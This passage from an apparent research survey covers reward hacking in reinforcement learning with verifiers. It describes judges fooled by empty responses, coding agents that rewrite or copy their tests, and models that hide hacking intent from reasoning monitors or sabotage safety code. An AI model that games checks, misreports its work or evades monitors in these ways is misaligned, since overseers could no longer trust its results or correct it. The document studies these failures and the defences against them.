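An answer matcher does not check how the policy reached its answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a survey in which Wang and colleagues identify this as the main weakness of RLVR. The list of eastbound trains is an extreme example, because it gives the right directions but none of the reasoning the puzzle calls for.

Training corrects some invalid methods without checking the reasoning. If a policy simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, it gets the correct answer, 1/4. If it crosses out the twos in 12/24, it also gets 1/4, but the correct answer is 1/2. A method that works only by accident loses reward on other problems, so a varied training set should make it less common.

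Lucky guesses are a bigger problem when there are few possible answers. If a policy guesses at random on a question with four options, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of eight rollouts will be correct. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the chance is 0.8 percent. When a guess is correct, the update reinforces the reasoning that came before it. If the policy can sometimes reason soundly, doing so should still earn more reward than guessing over many questions.

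Invalid methods that usually work are harder to remove. A policy might calculate the first few cases of a problem, notice a pattern and assume it continues. For example, if we join every pair of points on a circle with straight lines, one to five points can divide the circle into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions, but six points give at most 31, not 32. Competition problems often do have simple patterns, so this habit could earn almost as much reward as a proof, and an accuracy curve would not show which method the policy used.

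There is little direct evidence about how often RLVR strengthens such habits. Yue and colleagues read a small sample of reasoning and found that valid derivations survived training, but the sample doesn't show how often correct answers came from invalid reasoning. To measure this, someone would have to read a random sample of rewarded responses at several points in training. A formal proof checker would reject the unsupported step in the circle problem, but only if the formal statement required a proof of the general formula and not just the right number.

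## Exact checkers compared with model judges and rubrics

A language model can read the reasoning that an answer matcher ignores, and it can recognize a correct answer in an unfamiliar format. Developers therefore use language models as judges, either alongside an exact checker or on tasks that have none. A judge often returns a pass or a fail like an exact checker, but it is a neural network, as a reward model is. If overoptimization comes from using a neural network to produce the score, it should reappear when a judge is added to the matcher or replaces it.

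### One set of problems, several checkers

*From Accuracy to Robustness*, by Huang and colleagues, makes the most direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of math problems. One run used only an answer matcher, and the others added a small judge model that graded only the answers the matcher had rejected. To track the true reward, they had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

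One judge was a distilled DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers made another by fine-tuning that model on about 20,000 example judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. The other two, general-verifier and xVerify-3B, were public models already trained to compare answers.

| Judge added to the matcher | Precision on a fixed set | Recall on a fixed set | Meaningless or manipulative answers the judge accepts | Best average accuracy after training |
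|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 93.5% | – | 55.0% |
| Untrained DeepSeek model | 98.6% | 96.8% | 12.3% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuned DeepSeek model | 98.3% | 97.3% | 18.8% | 55.6% |
| general-verifier | 99.4% | 98.7% | 7.7% | 57.0% |
| xVerify-3B | 99.2% | 97.7% | 0.4% | not reported |

Fine-tuning raised the judge's average precision across four datasets from 68 to 73 percent, and its recall from 49 to 62 percent, on the answers it had to assess. However, the fine-tuned judge did worse than the original when it supplied the reward in training. The training reward and the true reward stayed close for about 450 steps, then the training reward jumped and the true reward fell steeply. The 55.6 percent accuracy in the table comes from the best checkpoint, so it does not reflect the later drop.

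The same judge failed on two other datasets. The rewards diverged at about step 400 on a harder set of math problems and after about 200 steps on general science questions. The policy trained on the science questions scored 35.9 percent on a science benchmark, compared with 36.4 percent for the untrained policy and 41.4 percent for a policy trained with the matcher alone.

The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of random characters. In one example, the correct answer was 0.3 and the judge treated the policy's answer as a set containing 0.3. The matcher rejects such answers, but this gives no protection because every answer it rejects goes to the judge, and approval from either one is enough.

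A pass/fail reward from a judge can therefore reproduce the rise and fall of overoptimization, but the fall here was more sudden than in Gao and colleagues' gradual curve. Because the policy improved for hundreds of steps before it found an answer that the judge always passed, a curve fitted to the first 400 steps would not have predicted the fall.

The other three judges did not cause a fall. With xVerify-3B, the gap between the two rewards never exceeded 0.004 at the checkpoints Huang and colleagues report, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was highest at the last one, step 550. They attribute this partly to xVerify giving its verdict directly, whereas the fine-tuned judge first writes out reasoning, which a strange answer can derail.

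It is harder to explain why the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge but not the original. In tests on meaningless answers, the original judge accepted single symbols 24 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the fine-tuned judge, but it accepted random strings more often, 21 percent compared with 11. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge, but the same policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge with both kinds of answer. The prompts may also have mattered. In the accuracy tests, the original judge received only the two answers to compare, while the fine-tuned judge also received the question. If the researchers kept those prompts during training, the judges differed in both fine-tuning and prompt.

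### Responses that contain no answer

A model judge can be much more likely to accept an empty response when it sees the question. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested judges with ten responses that contain no answer, such as a colon or the words "Thought process:". On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-72B accepted these responses 79 percent of the time when it saw the question, the response and the reference answer, but only 3 percent of the time when the researchers removed the question.

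A failed training run revealed the weakness in using Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence surged. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94 percent of the outputs became "Thought Process:". The judge had looked reliable by the usual measure, which is accuracy on VerifyBench, a public benchmark of human-checked verdicts.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Average acceptance of the ten empty responses |
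|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% |

Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM-7B by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 ordinary verdicts and 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong answers. Its accuracy is almost the same as that of Qwen2.5-72B, but it almost never accepts an empty response. Math-Verify's accuracy on the same benchmark is only 67 percent, so a developer who chose by accuracy would prefer Qwen2.5-72B to Math-Verify, even though Qwen2.5-72B was the judge that led to collapse.

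A simple calculation shows why this weakness is so damaging. Qwen2.5-72B accepts "Thought process:" on 88 percent of MATH problems. If it also accepts every correct answer and rejects every serious wrong one, a policy that solves 60 percent of the problems earns 0.60 on average by trying and 0.88 by writing the phrase. GPT-4o accepts the phrase on 22 percent of the problems, so trying pays better once the policy solves more than that. (A policy could still do better by using the phrase only on problems where it works.)

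Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, repeated this kind of training to estimate how often it fails. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on MATH problems, with Qwen3-30B as the judge, in ten runs that differed only in random seed. Five runs collapsed, as did three of ten on GSM8K. Most of the wrong responses the judge accepted were empty.

Gupta and Joshi say a run "collapsed" if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses out of 8,000, a low threshold of 2.5 percent. The median MATH run had 168 accepted wrong responses, so a few very bad runs account for much of the average of 655. Accuracy averaged 15.4 percent over the MATH runs, compared with 19.0 percent in runs with a judge they had fine-tuned to reject such responses. They treat these accuracies as only a rough guide. The experiment is good evidence that policies find empty responses by themselves, but weaker evidence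 that true reward falls by a large amount.

None of the 20 runs with the hardened judge collapsed. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, also exploited the original judge less. In three runs, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 of the policy's wrong responses. This policy solves more problems, so it has less reward to gain from an empty response. When every serious attempt in a group passes, an empty response that also passes gets no positive advantage.

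Li, Wu and Liu also trained the small policy with a judge called general-verifier, and all five runs collapsed. When a response stopped before giving an answer, the judge filled in the missing answer and approved it. In their earlier audit, the same judge had accepted none of the meaningless responses on MATH, because the audit did not include unfinished solutions. Huang and colleagues saw no divergence with a judge of the same name, although the two papers cite different sources for it and may not mean the same model. If they do, the results may differ because Huang and colleagues extracted the final answer before passing it to the judge.

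These failures suggest that omitting written reasoning may not protect a judge, since Qwen3-30B and Qwen2.5-72B both gave only a yes or no. Zhao and colleagues found that asking for reasoning and taking a majority of five verdicts lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of empty responses from 67 to 51 percent, but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 13 to 40 percent. xVerify's training may have protected it more than its output format did.

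### Rubrics

Open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, have no single correct answer to check a response against, so developers write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. A judge then decides which criteria the response meets. The proxy reward can be wrong either because the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet or because the rubric leaves out something important.

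Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these errors. They trained policies on medical and science questions with a weak or a strong judge, then had a panel of three frontier models apply the same rubrics. To test the rubrics, they asked models to compare responses without a rubric.

The weak judge's gains did not carry over to the panel. Gupta and Joshi report that, on medical questions, the share of the judge's new credits that the panel considered wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent during training. The judge often gave full credit when a response met only half of a criterion. For example, if a criterion required both a drug and its dose, a response that named only the drug could pass. The judge also credited points that a response only implied.

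At the start of training, the weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3 percent of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8 percent, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.83. Random errors at those rates would have slowed training only slightly, but the policy increasingly produced responses that the judge misjudged. Late in training, about a third of the new credits were still correct, so the growing share of wrong credits does not by itself prove that the true reward fell.

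Under the strong judge, the share of wrong credits did not grow in this way. But models comparing the responses without a rubric chose the untrained policy's response on 78.4 percent of prompts. Training had made responses more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

A rubric can favor the worse response even when the judge applies it perfectly. Suppose a rubric lists ten useful pieces of advice about a child's fever. One response includes nine of them and a dangerous false claim, while another includes seven and no errors. The judge gives the first response the higher score because no criterion covers false claims. A more accurate judge would not fix this, just as a better answer matcher would not have made DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning easier to read.

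The 78.4 percent also depends on models' preferences. The panel agreed reasonably well with medical and science experts on individual criteria, but Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out errors that the panel shares with the training judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes. A panel of three may therefore provide less independent evidence than it seems to.

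A policy can learn to mislead even the gold judge, the model used to measure the true reward. In a study by Liu and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies exploited every judge that gave verdicts without reasoning, whatever its size. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored well with the gold judge, but partly by writing responses that misled it. Gao and colleagues' method of tracking the true reward with a stronger model works only while the policy cannot mislead that model.

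Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, policies began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 training steps and never exploited the other two. Policies took longer to exploit biases that were less connected to the task. A 300-step run could therefore have ended before a policy began to exploit some of these biases, making the judge look safe.

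### Scoring steps and counting votes

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can be used to reward valid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi report that when Agrawal and colleagues used such a model as the reward for whole solutions, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1 to 31.2 percent. Tiwari and colleagues found that rephrasing a policy's solutions removed 43 percent of its gain in reward, which means that much of what the policy had learned was a style that the reward model scored highly.

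Agrawal and colleagues avoided the reward hacking by using the answer checker as the main reward and the process reward model only when every rollout in a group failed.

Other methods don't use an answer key. The policy answers each question several times, and a program rewards the responses that match the most common answer. The comparison is exact, but the reference answer comes from the policy itself.

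At first, these rewards can be more accurate than the majority answers used as the key. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the majority answer was correct on only 37 percent of questions, yet 92 percent of rewards were correct. Suppose that, out of 16 responses, two give the same wrong answer, one is correct, and the other 13 each give a different wrong answer. The program wrongly rewards the two that agree and wrongly rejects the correct one, but it rightly rejects the other 13, so 13 of its 16 rewards, or 81 percent, are correct.

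When the answer key for a question is wrong, an exact checker accepts no correct responses and some wrong ones. J, the acceptance rate for correct responses minus the rate for wrong ones, is therefore negative, and the reward favors a wrong answer. If training increases the number of responses giving that answer from 2 to 14 out of 16, the average reward rises from 0.13 to 0.88. If one of the other two responses is correct, the share of responses the checker scores correctly falls to 6 percent, although the key has not changed.

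In a longer run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80 to 48 percent within about 260 steps while the proxy reward kept rising. In another, the share of correct responses fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent as the training reward rose. Small training sets can give better results. In one case, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 12.9 to 40.2, but the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which also improved on that benchmark with random rewards.

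A formal check can prevent the damage. Chen and colleagues, whose method Gupta and Joshi summarize, used the majority answer for training only if a model could prove it in Lean. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 percent accuracy over nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 percent when trained on the true answers.

### Degree of exactness or ease of exploitation

One reading of these comparisons is that the more accurate a reward is, the less harm it should do. The rubric experiments support this, since exploitation grew under the weak judge but not under the strong one. Gupta and Joshi report experiments from VerifyBench in which judges that were at most 81 percent accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92 percent accurate improved it. When Plesner and colleagues used model judges to grade code, the best validation reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge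 and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one.

Accuracy on a fixed set is only a rough guide to how well a verifier works in training. Qwen2.5-72B is above the 92 percent line, yet it led to collapse. Math-Verify is far below the 81 percent line, but matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, which a policy cannot exploit by writing nonsense. Better classification can also help little, as xVerify's small gain over Math-Verify showed. Gupta and Joshi cite a checklist-based judge that was less accurate than specialized reward models on a benchmark but trained better policies.

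Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the harm from an error depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce it. This explains why judges with nearly equal accuracy can have such different effects. It also fits Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, in which the judge that extracted reasons made mistakes but barely lowered the true reward. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and several main results come from a single run or a single pair of policy and judge.

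*AdvJudge-Zero* provides some of the best evidence for this conclusion. When the researchers hardened the judge by changing its response to certain wrong answers, the collapses stopped. But hardening also reduced the judge's total number of false positives, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of how often a judge is wrong from the effect of how easily a policy can exploit it.

It is also hard to measure in advance how easily a policy can exploit a reward. Audits with meaningless answers flagged the original DeepSeek judge, which the policy never exploited, and missed the weakness of general-verifier, which led to collapse in every run. Exploitation also depends on the policy, since a weak one has more to gain from an empty response, while a more capable one may find flaws that a weak one cannot. Until researchers can predict which flaws a policy will find, the conclusion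 will be more useful for explaining failures than for preventing them.

Exactness still helps because it limits which wrong responses can pass. A policy can satisfy a sound answer matcher only by producing the right answer to each problem, so no single phrase will pass on all of them. Many of the judges' weaknesses didn't depend on the problem, so one empty response passed on most problems. But an exact program can have the same weakness. The checker for the train puzzles accepted a list of names every time.

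Training policies with Master-RM-7B and Qwen2.5-72B as judges could be a sharper test of whether a judge's exploitability matters more than its accuracy, since the two are equally accurate on VerifyBench but differ greatly in how often they accept empty responses. If exploitability matters more, a policy trained with Master-RM-7B should keep improving where one trained with Qwen2.5-72B collapses. Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have tested Master-RM only on fixed responses, not as a reward in training.

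## Reward hacking when the model can change or inspect its tests

A coding agent opens files, runs programs and edits the project it is working on, and the tests that decide its reward may be in the same directory. If the agent rewrites those tests or copies the expected outputs from them, the checker can apply its rule correctly and still reward a response that doesn't solve the task.

Rewriting the tests is an unusually broad shortcut because a policy that disables its tests passes on every problem. In Li and colleagues' terms, this mistake has a universality of 1.

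### Training with tests that the policy can overwrite

*Steering RL Training*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by ariaw, Engels and Nanda, describes a simple version of the problem. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medium and hard LeetCode programming exercises. A loophole let the policy replace the function that ran the tests. The prompt named this function but did not mention the loophole. They counted a response as a hack if it passed the policy's own tests but failed the real ones.

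Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09 percent of its responses, or about once every four training steps at 256 responses per step. In every run, hacks outnumbered correct responses after about 80 to 100 of the 200 steps. On new problems, the trained model hacked 79 percent of the time, and in another 14 percent of cases it solved the problem but still replaced the tests. A model trained without the loophole almost never hacked, so the behaviour came from training with the loophole, not from misunderstanding the prompt.

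Towards the end of some runs, the policy shifted from both solving the problem and replacing the tests to only replacing the tests. Both behaviors earned full reward, so the reward did not favor correct solutions.

Hacking can also decline before it becomes dominant. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave similar access to two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. A response earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. Both models went through the same three phases in five repeated runs.

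1. In roughly the first ten steps, many responses replaced the tests, but with new tests that their own solutions failed. These attempts earned little.
2. Until about step 25, the policies mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success.
3. After that, they replaced the tests with ones that could not fail, and this strategy took over.

Someone who stopped at step 20 would have concluded that the policy had tried hacking, gained nothing and given it up.

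Wu and Tang argue that models return to hacking because they earn too little reward from legitimate solutions. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding correct solutions and never returned to hacking, but Llama, which solved fewer, did. In another experiment, they kept the problems the same and limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update. Hacking took over sooner when the limit was lower. This second experiment is better evidence for their explanation, because easier problems also differ from hard ones in ways other than how often models solve them.

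GRPO's formula helps explain the result. With a pass/fail reward, each passing response has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m), where m is the share of the group that passes. A hack that is the only passing response out of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, which falls to 0.88 if eight honest solutions also pass.

The effect on true reward was large. The table compares models trained with and without access to the tests. Hack rates come from LeetCode problems where the model could replace the tests, and accuracies come from problems where it could not.

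| Model | Could replace tests in training | Hack rate | LeetCode accuracy | HumanEval accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% | 57.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% | 43.2% |

These figures compare performance with clean training, not with the models' starting point. Much of the loss may come from a habit of replacing the tests, since a response that does only this fails once the replacement stops working, even if the model could have solved the problem. The smaller loss on HumanEval suggests that the models kept most of their programming ability.

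Wu and Tang created the access on purpose and do not claim it is typical of commercial training. *Steering RL Training* argues that a researcher could easily leave a similar loophole by accident.

### Hacking learned from another model's examples

The clearest measurements of proxy and true reward come from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026). It gives a model a few numbers and a target, and asks for an expression that reaches the target using each number once. For example, with the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the target 22, 3 × 5 + 7 works. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the tests, and it can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 if the tests pass. The true reward comes from a separate program that checks the expression against the original numbers and target. The researchers never used the true reward in training.

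Write access alone often did not cause hacking. Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack, while the other six got better at the game.

The researchers then added a common preparatory step, fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2 percent of these, or roughly 190, were hacks that o4-mini had written when it could not find an answer, and the tests could not filter them out.

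After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. Within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, some that had previously resisted hacking began to do it. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80 to 90 percent during training and more than 96 percent in the final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. Gupta and Joshi counted two of the six fine-tuned models as hackers, so contaminated examples raised the risk of hacking without making it certain.

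Gupta and Joshi also report that true reward collapsed in those two models but levelled off in the two that had discovered hacking by themselves. The same loophole therefore led to either a plateau or full overoptimization, depending on the model and its earlier training.

Khalifa and colleagues tested the effect of contamination with smaller sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were hacks. Llama-3.2-3B ended with a hack rate of about 80 percent in all three cases, and reached it sooner with more contamination. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19 percent with the 5 percent set and at around 50 percent with the other two. The 5 percent set contained only 100 hacks, fewer than the original set, yet Llama-3.2-3B hacked far more after training on it than after training on the original. This suggests that the proportion of hacks matters more than their number.

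The examples also shaped how the models hacked. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's hacks, almost always altered the tests. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack on its own, changed the problem to match an expression it could calculate.

Some of the reward hacking carried over to ordinary programming problems. The researchers showed the trained models up to three tests for each HumanEval problem and hid the rest. GPT-5-nano judged whether solutions that passed the visible tests had copied the expected values or returned fixed answers. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of these solutions judged to be hacks rose from 0.04 before any training to 0.41 after reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.03 after fine-tuning and 0.17 after reinforcement learning, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the increase.

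These shares include only solutions that passed the visible tests, so they can also rise because fewer honest solutions pass. If 2 of 50 passing solutions were hacks before training and 14 of 34 afterwards, the share would rise tenfold but the number only sevenfold. GPT-5-nano's verdicts also agreed only moderately to substantially with human judgments. Even so, the models learned to alter files in a number game and then copied answers in a different task, which suggests a general tendency to exploit tests.

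### Penalties, monitors and cleaner data

In the number game, removing the hacked examples before fine-tuning kept hacking near zero throughout reinforcement learning. True reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition. This filtering requires checking every example accurately, but only once.

Khalifa and colleagues also tried penalizing hacks during training by cutting their reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Each penalty brought the hack rate below 20 percent, and true reward kept improving. Telling the model not to alter the tests stopped hacking faster, but the stricter wording of this instruction drove true reward to zero.

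Under GRPO, a partial penalty for hacking has no effect when no response in the group solves the problem honestly, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a hack earns 0.25 and an honest solution earns 1, the hack gets an advantage of −0.15 in a group with rewards of 1, 0.25, 0 and 0. In a group with rewards of 0.25, 0, 0 and 0, it gets +1.73, the same as without the penalty. The penalties probably worked because the model could already solve many of the problems.

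In the number game, a program can detect every hack by checking whether the policy changed a file. Other tasks need a monitor, which may be wrong. *Steering RL Training* compares two methods that use a monitor, a penalty and screening. When the monitor flags a response, the penalty cancels the reward for passing, while screening leaves the response out of the update. With a perfect monitor, both methods held the hacking rate below 1 percent, and the policies became better at programming than the model trained without a loophole.

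Penalties were safer than screening when monitors were imperfect. Across all monitors, hacking exceeded 20 percent in one run with penalties and in four with screening. If a monitor misses a tenth of hacks, a hack still receives a tenth of the reward on average, so hacking has a higher expected reward than trying to solve any problem that the policy solves less than one time in ten.

A monitor's overall accuracy did not predict whether it would prevent hacking. Penalties based on a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, eliminated hacking even though the probe was only about 80 percent accurate during training. With penalties based on a perfect monitor with 10 percent of its verdicts flipped, the model learned to hack in one of three runs. A model judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85 to 95 percent of hacks, and its penalties also kept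 hacking from taking over. The judge penalized many honest solutions too, so the policies learned less programming.

A monitor that affects the reward becomes part of the proxy reward, and a policy can learn to exploit it. In runs where hacking took over, monitor accuracy fell by about 16 points from the start to the end of training. In one of these runs, the policy's responses grew much longer, and the judge was worse at assessing long responses. There were too few runs to show that policies learned to evade the monitors. The comparison between penalties and screening is also uncertain because each setting had only three runs.

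Wu and Tang tried to detect hacks from the model's activations without using any examples of hacked code. They wrote pairs of sentences about other subjects, one describing a shortcut and one an honest approach, and found the direction in the activations that separated them. During training, they scored each response along this direction and standardized the scores within its group. A response with an above-average score z had its reward r changed to

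r′ = r · (1 − α/(1 + e^(−z)))

At the paper's setting of α = 2, the new reward is negative whenever z and r are positive, even for an honest solution. This reward lowered Phi-4-mini's hack rate from 99.9 to 24.9 percent and raised its LeetCode accuracy from 1.2 to 12.0 percent, compared with 15.2 percent when the model had no access to the tests. Penalties from a model judge did somewhat worse, with a hack rate of 31.6 percent and an accuracy of 8.1 percent.

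Another approach is inoculation prompting, in which researchers ask the model to exploit the loophole during training and drop that request afterwards, hoping the model will hack only when asked. This nearly eliminated hacking at test time in the number game, but results varied widely in *Steering RL Training*, where some models still hacked in most of their responses.

### Reports from large training runs

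In March 2025, OpenAI published an early account of hacking during training, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* by Baker and colleagues. According to Khalifa and colleagues, a reasoning model with access to the code and its tests first learned obvious hacks, such as rewriting the grading scripts. Under stronger optimization, it kept hacking at high rates but hid its intent when writing out its reasoning. *Steering RL Training* cites the same report as evidence that models can learn to evade monitors that read their reasoning. When a monitor detects fewer hacks, the model may therefore be hacking less or hiding it better.

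In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described reward hacking in coding environments from the company's production training. Models that learned to reward hack in these environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests, for example by sabotaging safety-related code.

Both reports show that hacking can arise in large models as well as in small ones trained with a deliberate loophole. They do not show how common it is across a laboratory's training, because outsiders cannot see most of the tasks or repeat the runs.

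### Tests of finished models

Outside researchers can instead measure how often finished models hack when given the chance. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks, such as finding the cause of a fault in a large log or making a program faster. The models worked with files and programs, and a grader outside their reach recalculated the results. A separate program searched each run's record for hacks, such as reading the grader's files, faking an intermediate result or changing the code that measured performance.

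DeepSeek-V3 hacked in 0.6 percent of cases (95 percent interval 0.1 to 2.6) and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9 percent (10.0 to 18.5), so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The models share an architecture and pretraining data, but after pretraining R1-Zero was trained only with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly on supervised examples.

This is good evidence that the two kinds of training lead to different behaviour, but it does not isolate the effect of optimization. R1-Zero also lacked the supervised training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and that difference alone could make it more likely to take shortcuts. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason.

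Comparisons within other companies are harder to interpret. At OpenAI, rates ranged from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for the reasoning model o3. At Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked in 3.9 percent of cases and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. Thaman classes the older model as more focused on reasoning and so treats this as further support for a link with reinforcement learning, although the rate fell with the newer release.

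*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) found a similar decline in hacking across successive Anthropic reasoning models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7, but no significant trend over time across all developers. Each model worked on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench in a directory where it could read and edit most of the tests.

According to Gabor and colleagues, Anthropic's classifier flagged hacking in 14 percent of Claude Sonnet 4's responses on tasks prone to it, and in 1 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The figures come from the company's September 2025 system card for Sonnet 4.5. Gabor and colleagues also note that Anthropic released neither the tasks nor evidence of the classifier's accuracy.

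The decline may be partly due to the models improving while the benchmark stayed the same. Suppose a model hacks on a tenth of the problems it cannot solve and never on the others. If it solves 40 percent of the benchmark, its hack rate is 6 percent. If a later version solves 90 percent, the rate falls to 1 percent, even though the model is just as likely to hack on a problem it cannot solve. Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out this kind of shift towards harder tasks.

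Thaman's benchmark provides some evidence that models hack more when tasks are harder. Each task had a harder version with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, but the same opportunities to hack. Successful honest solutions typically took 23 actions on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones. All 13 models hacked more on the harder versions. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from 13.9 to 22.3 percent for R1-Zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from zero to 1.8 percent, which is small enough that it could be chance. Similarly, Wu and Tang found that hacking returned during training when honest solutions were scarce.

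Tests that reject correct answers create the same pressure. On nine of the *EvilGenie* problems, the tests accepted only one of several valid answers or contradicted the instructions. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5, wrote expected answers into its program on four of these nine and on one of the other 145. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the result suggests that overly strict tests, which are common in collections such as SWE-Gym, could encourage hacking as well as withhold reward from good solutions.

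Hacking also makes it harder to measure what models can do, because an undetected hack counts as a success. Gabor and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found hacks in 18 of 789 attempts (2.3 percent) by GPT-5 at METR's own tasks in 2025. They saw a rate of 0.7 percent for the same model on problems with sound tests, and suggest that the difference may arise because METR's tasks are more complex.

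### Why there is no full curve yet

To plot failure against optimization, researchers need to measure one policy's true reward repeatedly during training, on tasks where the policy can reach the tests. The number game comes closest to this. It has an exact true reward, which fell in some runs while the proxy rose. But the training experiments with known loopholes used models of at most about 8 billion parameters, and those on LeetCode lasted only 200 steps. Gupta and Joshi note that no training studies yet cover agentic verification, where the checker scores what an agent does with its tools over many steps.

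Tests of finished models cover larger models and more realistic tasks, but we see each model at only one point in its training. Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning it received, which loopholes it met, or whether the developer penalized hacking. A lower hacking rate in a newer model could come from better environments or added penalties, even if further optimization against a flawed checker would make hacking worse. R1-Zero and V3 had entirely different post-training, so we cannot treat them as earlier and later points in the same training run.

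The evidence on whether hacking grows with training is therefore mixed. In small models that found a reliable loophole, hacking grew quickly, usually to most responses. Most models in the number game never found the loophole without contaminated examples, and finished models show no common trend. Averaging these results into one curve would hide the main difference between runs, which is whether the policy finds a working hack.

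### How much hardening removes

A developer can prevent much of this hacking by keeping the tests out of the policy's reach. Wu and Tang say restricting access is usually simpler than their method, and Khalifa and colleagues recommend read-only tests along with checks for altered files. If the agent needs to edit tests as part of its work, the developer can calculate the reward with a separate copy of them.

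Thaman protected the grading files, limited access to other files, varied intermediate results and checked each step. These changes cut the average hack rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent, so the protections did not simply make the tasks harder. This is strong evidence that most hacks by current models in such tasks are avoidable. It also weakens the argument that strong optimization inevitably leads to hacking, since the same models hacked far less in the protected environment.

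The true hack rate after hardening could be several times higher than the measured 0.8 percent. Thaman reviewed 50 runs that the detection program had not flagged and found no hacks, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out hacks in around 5 percent of unflagged runs.

A low hacking rate in a finished model is also weak evidence of what further training would do. In *Steering RL Training*, attempts to hack started at 0.09 percent of responses and became dominant within about 100 steps. Hacks that remain in a hardened environment may be less dangerous, because a policy may not be able to reuse them across many tasks. But the models in Thaman's test were not trained in the hardened environments, where reinforcement learning would strengthen any hack that still worked.

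Hardening also doesn't fix incomplete tests, so a wrong program can still pass without tampering with them. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler hacks and evaluations become more complex, unless developers keep improving their defences.
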